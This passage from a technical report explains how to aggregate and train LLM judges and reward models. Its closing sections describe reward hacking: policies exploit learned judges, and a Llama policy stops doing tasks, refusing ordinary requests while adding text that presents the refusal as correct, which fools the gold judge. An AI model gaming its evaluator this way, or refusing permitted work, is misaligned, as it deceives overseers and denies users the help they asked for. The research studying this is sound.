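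With K = 3, J1's whole ranking is kept, because at least three judges support each of its ten pairs. With K = 4, all four judges must agree on the order of each pair. This rules out keeping A with B, B with C, C with D, or D with E, so the longest remaining subsequence is A, C, E.

The pseudocode in the same paper differs from this description in ways that affect the labels. It checks only neighboring answers in the subsequence. Suppose four judges rank four answers, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, and DABC. Three judges support A over B, three support B over C, and three support C over D. With K = 3, the pseudocode therefore accepts ABCD, although three of the four judges put D above A. The pseudocode also counts ties as support, and ties are common when judges grade ten answers from 1 to 5.

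The pseudocode then adds the omitted answers at the bottom, in the chosen judge's order. For J1 to J4 with K = 4, this turns A, C, E into A, C, E, B, D. The result places E above B, although all four judges ranked B above E. A developer who uses the rule should check every pair and leave the omitted answers out.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues used this method to build the RABench benchmark. They combined 50 principles with prompts from RewardBench and had ten models write answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from four developers, then scored and ranked the answers. Two people checked whether each consensus ranking followed its principle, and the team kept only the rankings that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

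The two people agreed on 89% of rankings, with a kappa of 0.57. If they were about equally strict, these figures imply that each accepted about 85% of the rankings and both accepted about 79%. So roughly one consensus label in five failed the check, even with four strong judges. The scorer's training labels came from a similar process without the human check, so a person might reject a similar share of them.

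The check was also fairly lenient, because finding a finished ranking reasonable is easier than producing the same ranking independently, and people may accept several orders of the same answers. RABench also favors the judges that labeled it. GPT-4.1, which helped create the labels, had the highest accuracy of the models tested, at 82.5%.

### When one judge fails

Judges sometimes fail outright instead of making an ordinary mistake. They may refuse to grade, give every answer the top score, or return text from which the software extracts the wrong number. If judge i fails with probability α_i and then gives an average score of q_i, the expected panel mean for an answer of true quality y is

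y + (1/N) × Σ α_i(q_i − y),

assuming that the judges are otherwise unbiased. Suppose an answer deserves 8 out of 10, and one of four judges fails on a tenth of items and returns 0. The mean is then too low by 0.2 on average. If the software instead reads a stray number in the text as a score of 8,000, the mean is too high by about 200. This is the sense in which Acharya and colleagues show that one failing judge can move the mean without limit. Adding judges is no guarantee, because a large enough error can outweigh any number of them.

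A judge can shift the mean score without limit only by giving scores outside the scale, which a range check catches. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge of four can shift the mean by at most 2.5 points. That can still move the best answer to last place if the judge fails on that answer and grades the others normally.

RoPoLL, the method of Acharya and colleagues, replaces the mean with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the median. If four judges give 8, 7, 8 and 0, the mean is 5.75 and the median is 7.5. When judges score several criteria, each judge's scores form a point. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, and recalculates the weighted mean until the estimate stops changing.

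Taking the median of each criterion separately is simpler but misses some failures. If good judges give about 2.5 on each of two criteria scored out of five, a failed verdict of 0 and 5 is within the range on each criterion, but its combined distance from the good judges' scores is about 3.5 points. The geometric median, which uses this combined distance, can withstand one arbitrary failure, but not two, in a panel of three or four.

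Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges on HelpSteer 2. They replaced 30% of verdicts with random combinations of the lowest and highest scores. The root-mean-square error of a panel of small models was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Mistral Large 3, a single model with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median increased a panel's error by at most 6.4% and typically by about 1%.

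Most judges produce far less corruption than this. Unreadable verdicts averaged 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest judge reached 33% on HelpSteer 3. The software recorded these failures as zeros, and in the tests with zeros the mean and the geometric median performed about equally well. A developer can also detect unreadable verdicts and ask the judge again, so the robust mean is mainly useful against failures that look like valid scores.

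Rankings provide some of this protection without any special method, because each judge can give an answer at most 4 of the 16 possible Borda points. If J3 failed and returned the list backwards, as E, D, C, B, A, the totals would be 12, 9, 8, 7 and 4, and the consensus order wouldn't change.

A robust rule reduces the influence of an outlying judge, whether that judge is wrong or right. If three judges overrate a well-formatted answer and the fourth notices that it is wrong, the answer's median rank will still be too high.

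### What to do with disputed pairs

A developer can discard disputed verdicts, keep a partial order, or record the disagreement in a soft label. For J1 to J4, these choices leave different amounts of training data.

| Treatment | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Full ranking | 10, all treated as certain |
| Soft labels | 10, six labeled 1 and four labeled 0.75 |
| Unanimous pairs | 6 |
| Longest unanimous subsequence | 3 |

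Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) argue in *Selective Preference Aggregation* for partial orders, which leave a pair unranked instead of overruling the people who disagree. They compare two items only if at least a share 1 − τ of the judges agree on how to rank them, so the developer can choose how much dissent to overrule by setting τ. For items A to E, only the unanimous pairs can be compared when τ is 0, and all ten pairs can be compared when τ is 0.25.

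Keeping unanimous pairs is better than dropping whole answers, because the subsequence A, C, E loses three preferences that all four judges share: A over D, B over D and B over E. A full ranking is simpler to use, but it treats the 3–1 preference for A over B the same as the unanimous preference for A over E.

Discarding disputed pairs makes the remaining labels more accurate, because unanimous verdicts are right more often. But the two answers in a disputed pair are often close in quality, so a learned scorer trained without these pairs has no examples of choosing between two good answers. Discarding them also removes any pair in which one expert judge detected a flaw that the others missed.

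In Hu and colleagues' tests, the method of Kadekodi and colleagues averaged 53.9, about the same as majority voting and three points below removing cycles. But the tests required choosing a single best answer, which left little chance to measure the value of a method designed to abstain.

Soft labels seem the best default for disputed pairs when the judges are about equally trustworthy. They keep the close comparisons, and a label of 0.75 discourages a learned scorer from scoring A far above B. But the label doesn't show whether all four judges mildly favored A or three strongly favored A and one strongly favored B, so the separate verdicts are worth storing too.

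Judges share errors, so a 3–1 vote for response A doesn't mean that A is better with a probability of 75%, and a unanimous vote doesn't make it certain. With a few hundred trusted labels, a developer can measure how often each kind of vote is right and use that rate as the soft label. Based on Kohli's MNLI figures, a unanimous vote of nine judges would get a soft label of about 0.91, not 1. The trusted labels need to cover unanimous pairs as well as disputed ones, because the votes alone don't show when every judge is wrong.

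## Training a model to reproduce the panel's rankings

To train a scorer on consensus labels, a developer first has to choose a loss, the number that training minimizes. Different losses preserve different parts of the same ranking.

### Three losses for one ranking

Suppose the panel's consensus for three answers is A, B, C, and the scorer currently gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0.

The pairwise logistic loss splits the ranking into three pairs and adds up the usual reward-model loss for each. The loss is 0.31 for A over B, 0.31 for B over C, and 0.13 for A over C, which adds up to 0.75.

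The list loss treats the ranking as one event and asks how probable the scorer makes it under the Plackett–Luce model:

P(A, B, C) = e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

The loss is −log 0.49 = 0.72.

Regression takes an extra step, because the developer must first use the panel's verdicts to fit a rating to each answer, for example with the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the scorer to minimise the average squared difference between its scores and those ratings. If the scorer gives three answers scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their fitted ratings are also 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.

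| Scores for A, B, C | Pairwise loss | List loss | List loss, winner only | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.67 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but cuts the pairwise and list losses by more than half. Training on labels treated as certain therefore keeps widening the gaps between scores, whether or not the panel thought the answers differed much. Soft labels limit this. With a label of 0.75, the pairwise loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. Regression sets the gaps directly because it trains the model to match target scores.

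Here the list loss penalizes swapping B and C slightly more than swapping A and B, so it doesn't give the most weight to the top of the list. A developer who only needs the best answer can keep the first choice and drop the rest, as in the "winner only" column.

Adding the same constant to every score in a list changes neither the pairwise loss nor the list loss, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. This is a problem for a search engine that hides every document below a fixed score, but not for best-of-K selection or GRPO.

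### Regression on fitted ratings

*zELO* (Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search company ZeroEntropy used regression to train rerankers. The team collected 112,000 queries and retrieved 100 candidate documents for each. That makes 4,950 pairs per query, far too many to compare, so a panel of three frontier LLMs judged one random pair per query. Each LLM reasoned about both documents and gave a score between −1 and 1. The team reduced each score to a win, a tie or a loss and averaged the results.

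A smaller model then learned to reproduce these averages and made the remaining comparisons. In an early run on biomedical questions, models trained this way agreed with the panel's choice on about 93% of held-out pairs, compared with 75% to 81% for existing rerankers, though agreeing with the panel doesn't mean a choice is correct.

For each query, the smaller model compared 400 pairs. The team drew four random loops through the 100 documents, so that each document met eight others and a short chain of comparisons connected any two. They fitted Thurstone's model to the results because it matched the data slightly better than Bradley–Terry. The 400 comparisons are 8% of the distinct pairs, or 4% of the 10,000 cells in a 100-by-100 table, not the 0.4% of the full set that Pipitone and colleagues report. The three LLMs gave about 336,000 verdicts in this round. They would have given about 134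 million if they had made the smaller model's comparisons themselves.

Finally, the team trained two versions of the small open model Qwen3 to match the ratings, producing the rerankers zerank-1 and zerank-1-small. The fitting procedure makes each query's ratings add up to zero. A rating therefore shows only how a document compares with the query's other candidates, so the best of 100 useless documents can get the same rating as the best of 100 good ones.

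A further round used human labels to find mistakes. When the reranker had placed the document that people rated highest too far down, the team had the panel compare it with the document ranked just above it. The panel usually strongly preferred the one people had rated highest, so the error had arisen somewhere between the panel's verdicts and the reranker. The team added these pairs to the data and repeated the whole process.

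The table shows NDCG@10 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The "best rival" is the better of two rerankers from Cohere and Salesforce.

| Task | Before reranking | Best rival | zerank-1-small | zerank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.678 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.754 |
| Conversation | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.556 | 0.596 |
| Finance | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
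| Law | 0.703 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Medicine | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.796 |
| Science and engineering | 0.401 | 0.595 | 0.680 | 0.694 |

On four sets of private customer data, zerank-1 scored 0.06 to 0.14 higher than the best rival. ZeroEntropy ran these tests itself and didn't include a reranker trained on a single LLM's labels. The results are good evidence for the whole procedure but provide little evidence about whether three judges were better than one.

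For the successor, zerank-2, ZeroEntropy changed how it combines the judges by calibrating each LLM separately and giving more weight to the ones that have proved reliable. According to ZeroEntropy, it then trained an embedding model, zembed-1, on zerank-2's scores. Any bias that all the LLMs share can pass through each stage of training, and the later models are never given the original verdicts.

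### Keeping only the pairs that two families agree on

ShopRanker, a family of three rerankers for online shopping, is trained with the pairwise loss and much stricter labels. In *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) had Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma-4-31B compare products for real search queries. They kept a pair only if both judges picked the same product in both orders, which left about 4,400 pairs. They used a third judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only to help label the test set.

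The team trained the largest reranker, which has 8 billion parameters, on a mix of these pairs and general search data to preserve its broader skills. That model then scored about 135,000 combinations of query and product. The two smaller models learned to match its scores before a final round of training on the judged pairs.

The test set has 10,511 pairs of products that a working search engine had ranked next to each other. All three ShopRanker models beat the models they started from.

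| Parameters | Starting model | ShopRanker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| 8 billion | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Two of the three judges behind the test labels had also supplied the training labels, so some of this gain could come from copying their habits. The third judge, DeepSeek, supplied no training labels, which allows a partial check. On pairs where the three judges did not all agree, the largest model beat the strongest open rival, Jina-m0, by 5.2 points where DeepSeek had abstained, but by only 2.9 points where DeepSeek had picked a winner. Xue and colleagues conclude that the influence of the training judges may explain part of the gain, but not all of it. The two groups of pairs also differ in other ways, so the 2.3-point difference is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

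The largest model also learned a shortcut from the judges' choices. Among similar products, the judges preferred the cheaper one somewhat more often, and the model learned to favor low prices in general. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.0% when only one product was within the shopper's stated budget, but fell from 83.5% to 69.9% when both were within budget and the more expensive one was the better match. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on budget labels produced by a simple rule, reached 94.7% accuracy across both kinds of pair. Developers have little reason to ask a panel about requirements that a program can check.

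Xue and colleagues tried to collect more labels by sending the judges the pairs to which the current model gave the closest scores. The first round helped a little, but then the useful labels ran out. The share of pairs on which the judges clearly agreed fell from 26% to 6%, because the remaining pairs contained either two good products or two bad ones, which the judges called ties.

The team also trained the smallest model directly on grades from a panel of DeepSeek and Gemma. On hard development pairs, it scored 70.7%, compared with 78.3% when trained on labels from a ShopRanker reranker and 72.6% with no extra training. The panel's grades were consistent, but they cost so much that the model was trained on far fewer of them. In this case, a large number of second-hand labels from the reranker worked better than a small number directly from the panel.

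The rerankers learned only part of what the LLMs could tell about the products. GLM-5.3, a model from outside the panel, scored 91.9% on the test set with a plain prompt and no special training, 8.5 points more than the largest ShopRanker. However, it took 3.4 seconds per call, while the reranker took 26 milliseconds to score a product. Some of GLM's lead may come from preferences that LLMs share with one another but not with shoppers. No people checked the test labels, though Claude Opus 5 agreed with 43 of a sample of 45.

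### Rewarding a judge for matching the consensus

A generative judge writes its verdict as text, so a developer can't simply apply a ranking loss to its output. Supervised fine-tuning can instead train the model to reproduce example verdicts word for word, but it doesn't account for whether a wrong token makes a trivial difference to the ranking or reverses it.

For RewardAnything, Yu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a judge built on Qwen3-8B. In one call, the judge reads a written principle, a prompt and a list of answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. They trained it on about 4,000 lists with consensus labels from four LLMs, using GRPO to reinforce verdicts that came closer to the consensus.

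Format accounts for 15% of the reward. The verdict has to include reasoning, be readable by software, cover the answers, and give scores that match its own ranking. The other 85% depends on agreement with the consensus, which has four parts:

- a penalty for each pair in the wrong order, larger when the consensus scores are further apart
- a comparison of the overall spread of scores
- partial credit for scores close to the consensus scores
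- Kendall's tau, together with agreement about the top answers

If the consensus scores are 5, 2 and 1, reversing the first two answers receives a larger penalty than reversing the last two. The list loss in the earlier example penalized reversing the last two more.

On RABench, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for its starting model and 82.5% for GPT-4.1, one of the LLMs that had supplied the labels. Two other members of that panel scored lower than RewardAnything, DeepSeek-V3 with 80.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 72.8%. A model with 8 billion parameters can evidently reproduce a panel's consensus about as well as a strong member of the panel.

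Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9% |
| No reward for format | 78.5% |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9% |
| Pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| No principles | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

The last result is nine points below the untrained model. Yu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning led the model to memorise its examples. The model may also have learned to skip reasoning it needs, because the consensus labels it imitated contain only scores and rankings. The drop from training on pairs may look worse than it is, because RABench tests whole lists.

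RM-Bench tests models against labels that don't come from the panel. Its hard questions pair a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. RewardAnything scored 84.4% on these, compared with 76.7% for the next best model. Its overall score of 86.4% was also the highest, ahead of 83.9% for a version of the judge RM-R1 with four times as many parameters. But the overall score is an average over three levels of difficulty. Averaging over the four subject areas instead puts RM-R1 ahead, with 83.9% to RewardAnything's 83.1%.

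RewardAnything's accuracy on hard questions also depends on the written principle. The model scored 82.5% in a separate test when instructed to judge correctness alone. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. A principle that only listed accuracy and detail as goals could do worse than one that asked for good answers, presumably because it didn't specify which goal mattered more. Training on the consensus labels gave the model a general ability to apply instructions, but the developer still has to write instructions that suit the task.

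### Imitating a panel's discussion

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write out an entire panel discussion by itself. To collect training data, the team ran panels of three LLM evaluators on 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already labelled. The evaluators first gave separate verdicts. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise their views, and a final judge settled any remaining dispute. The team kept the roughly 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label and trained Qwen3-14B to reproduce them.

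If the filter removed only wrong verdicts, the panel matched the human label on about 43% of pairs. Random guessing would match about a third of the time, since the judges could also declare a tie. The verdicts kept for training all agree with the human labels, so the panel's main contribution was the reasoning. The filter also removed the pairs on which people and LLMs disagree, which may be the most useful ones for training a judge.

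The team then used reinforcement learning with four rewards. The main one gives 1 for a correct verdict and partial credit for a wrong one: 0.7 if most of the simulated speakers were right just before the end, 0.5 if most were right at the start, and 0.3 if at least one was. The other rewards cover the format and quality of the discussion, and penalise a discussion that turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict. During training, the weights shift towards the rewards furthest below target. Because one model writes all the speakers, it could get some partial credit by making them disagree.

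| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Trained on labels only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained on one model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained on separate verdicts and a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Trained on discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 87.5% |

The model trained on the panel's discussions scored one point higher on RewardBench and five points higher on RM-Bench than the model trained on its majority votes. Learning to write discussions also makes a model write more before it decides, so part of the gain might have come from extra reasoning of any kind. The panel, with 260 billion parameters in total, scored 94.5% on RewardBench, so the single model closed about three fifths of the gap between its starting score and the panel's. It took half as long as the panel to judge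 100 items.

Qian and colleagues argue that the simulated debate has a real effect. When a speaker changed its vote, the final verdict was right 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with the 50% they would expect if the changes were random. But the judge was right about as often over all items (91.3% and 87.5%), so these figures don't show that changing votes helped. A better test would compare the verdicts before and after discussion on the same items.

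### Whether disagreement is noise or signal

ShopRanker drops disputed cases, zELO averages them, RewardAnything looks for the part of the ranking that enough judges support, and JudgePanel tries to resolve them through discussion. The right treatment depends on why the judges disagree. Disputed labels are noise if they come from random mistakes, but if the judges value different things, the labels contain information about those values.

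Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, studied this with Donkey, a dataset of 10,000 open-ended prompts. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, so both answers were usually good and differed only slightly. Four judges labelled the pairs: the reward models Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, and the small chat models Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. Skywork agreed with ArmoRM on 63% of the pairs, with Qwen on 58%, and with Gemma on 53%, barely above chance.

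Yin and Shi trained a small Gemma 2 policy directly on the preferences. They used SimPO, a pairwise logistic loss that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy, so it needs no separate learned scorer. An LLM judge then scored the policies' answers to two sets of chat prompts. Training on any single judge's labels raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.7 to at least 48.2. The highest score, 54.8, came from training on the labels of Gemma, the judge that had agreed with Skywork least.

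| Training labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 10,000 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| Skywork | 10,000 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| Skywork, smaller sample | 6,000 | 47.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| ArmoRM, smaller sample | 6,000 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| Pairs on which both agree | 6,000 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
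| Agreed pairs, plus random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |

Random labels produced half of Skywork's gain on AlpacaEval 2, so much of the benefit there came from training on GPT-4o's answers, regardless of which ones the judge preferred. The labels also mattered, since reversing them on the agreed pairs lowered the average to 36.6, below the untrained policy's.

Models trained on pairs that both judges agreed on scored nearly four points higher than models trained on the same number of pairs selected by either judge alone. This is the study's best evidence for using consensus labels. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell when more judges had to agree, to 50.8 with three judges and 46.7 with four. But requiring more judges also left fewer pairs to train on (4,000 with three and 3,000 with four), so the drop doesn't show that the extra judges made the labels worse.

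Skywork and ArmoRM gave opposite labels to every disputed pair, so if one judge was right about quality, training on the other's labels should have done worse than training on random ones. Yet Skywork's labels raised the average by 1.8 points over random labels, and ArmoRM's made no difference. Length may explain some of this, because the Skywork policy's answers were about 50% longer than the ArmoRM policy's. The Skywork policy was ahead only on Arena-Hard, which used a plain win rate, and slightly behind on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Arena-Hard also has only 500 prompts, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

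How a developer asks for verdicts affects how much the judges disagree. The judges behind ShopRanker's test set could declare a tie, and did so for more than half of 23,000 close pairs. They named different winners on only 139 pairs, or 0.6%. Donkey required a winner for every pair, even when the answers were about equally good, so forced choices probably caused some of its disagreement. A tie option would have removed that part without discarding any real difference of opinion.

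### Learning how to combine the judges

A developer can train a model to combine the judges' scores instead of setting a fixed rule for disagreements. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each with its own criterion, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. They trained two kinds of aggregator on 80% of 2,000 answers. One converts each judge's score using a separate learned curve and adds the results, and the other is a small neural network. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the target scores that each method explains.

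| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of curves | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues report a 15% improvement over the mean. Linear regression alone achieved more than half of that improvement, and the neural network was hardly better than the curves, which are much easier to inspect.

The target scores came from an LLM rather than from people. The LLM played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and the team picked one at random to score each answer without identifying it to the aggregator. When the target was the average of all 14 characters, the curves' R² rose to 0.695. When the team trained a separate aggregator for each character, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Disagreement among the characters is therefore noise when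 the aggregator has no information about whose score it is predicting, but becomes useful when that information is available.

The learned aggregators were more robust than the mean when the team distorted some judges' scores, for example by making a judge too harsh. The mean lost up to 40% of its R². But these distortions kept each judge's answers in the same order, so an aggregator only had to adjust for a changed scale. Aggregators were more vulnerable to bad targets, and R² fell below 0.40 when half the simulated raters avoided the ends of the scale.

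The curves gave little weight to harmlessness, but that doesn't justify dropping the harmlessness judge. It will look unimportant if the training answers contain hardly anything harmful, and the developer may need it most on answers unlike those. For a panel that ranks answers on overall quality, a learned aggregator makes sense only if its target is real human labels or another anchor, because otherwise it learns to predict one more LLM.

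### How fine-tuned judges age

A learned scorer can become outdated when the policy it grades changes, and also when new models appear. Its example answers and judges' verdicts date from when the developer collected them. RewardAnything, for instance, still reproduces the judgments of LLMs from spring 2025 or earlier.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well judges evaluate newer models' answers, using questions with known solutions. They divided nine answer-writing models by ability into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50% and consisted mostly of newer models. They made pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution from each model's attempts. They then trained three open models as judges on pairs from either the weak or the strong group,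 using three training methods.

On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This drop is hard to attribute to the strong models' pairs being harder to judge, because eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' answers were more accurate on those answers than on weak models' answers.

Retraining judges on strong answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Their accuracy on weak answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a judge learns from weak answers and then from strong ones. This balanced accuracy on the two groups better than training on either alone.

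These judges learned from verified labels, so the study isolates the effect of ageing answers. When a scorer is trained on consensus labels, the panel that produced them ages too. A developer who updates the scorer should therefore collect new answers, have the current panel label them, and keep some older examples in the training data. Relabelling the old answers with a new panel would update the labels but leave the scorer just as unfamiliar with new answers.

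All the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. A developer who splits the data at random, so that answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, will overestimate a judge's accuracy on new questions. All the answers to a question should go in the same set, and a second test set should contain answers from a model released after the training data were collected.

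## How a policy exploits the judge that trains it

To observe a policy hacking its judge, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's answers at every stage of training. Collecting new human labels at each stage would cost too much, so in 2022 three researchers at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human labelers. Several later experiments have copied their design.

### A rising score and falling quality

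In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called the stand-in the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each small model by best-of-K selection or reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score peaked and then fell.

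The size of the fall depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the trained policy, takes the log of how many times more probable that policy makes each one than the starting policy does, and averages the results. For best-of-K selection, the divergence depends only on K:

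log K − (K − 1)/K.

This is 0.6 for the best of 4 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-K selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly exploitation reduces that improvement. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula from results for K up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Distances don't compare well between best-of-K and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain.

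Larger reward models were less prone to hacking. More labels also helped, but four passes over the same labels worked no better than one. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance. The policy's size made little difference to the hacking. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing the policy for drifting from that model had about the same effect as stopping early.

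Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model had learned from. Random error in the reward model can't explain it alone, because if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Retraining the reward model along the way should therefore help. If a developer retrains it k times, each stage covers a distance of only d/k, and the reinforcement learning formula gives a total gain of

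d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage, but didn't test it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits the gain. With M labeled pairs and an allowed divergence of D, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

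√(the smaller of log M and D).

Once D passes log M, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks reward hacking. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels help only a little. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 raises the limit by only about 29%. The labels in these experiments also came from the gold model, so they had none of the errors that judges on a panel share.

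### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale described a small policy whose behavior resembled such manipulation.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Training the judges with GRPO took 100 to 200 steps. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the finished judges for up to 1,200 steps.

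Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but the policies still hacked the judge. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, and none prevented the hacking.

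The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict this. The table shows that agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 test answers, and what happened to the policies.

| Judge | Alpha | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Hacking, as without the criteria |
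| 4B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.851 | Hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.860 | Hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to hacking. The 8B judge trained only on scores and the 4B judge trained on written reasoning had almost identical agreement but affected the policies very differently. Alpha measured agreement only on answers from ordinary models, not on the unusual answers that training produces.

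Policies trained against the two judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning received better scores from gpt-oss-120b, which improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But a Llama policy trained against the 4B judge had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests and added text that presented the refusal as correct. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

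The judging prompt already instructed gpt-oss-120b to mark down any answer designed to win a high score. The team rewrote the prompt to target this strategy, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, and 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, scored 86.8%. The two Qwen policies trained against the 4B judge scored lower, so the same training method doesn't always produce such an effective exploit.

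The small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, so that a trick that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, but it is also an OpenAI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another family would have given equally high scores. Gao and colleagues identified hacking by a falling gold score, but in this experiment the gold score rose, and the researchers discovered the hacking by reading the answers.

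### More accepted answers, but no more correct ones

Researchers can measure true quality directly on mathematics problems with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang gave them each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The reward was a judge's calibrated confidence that the solution was correct. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each, and tested the policies on 200 new problems.

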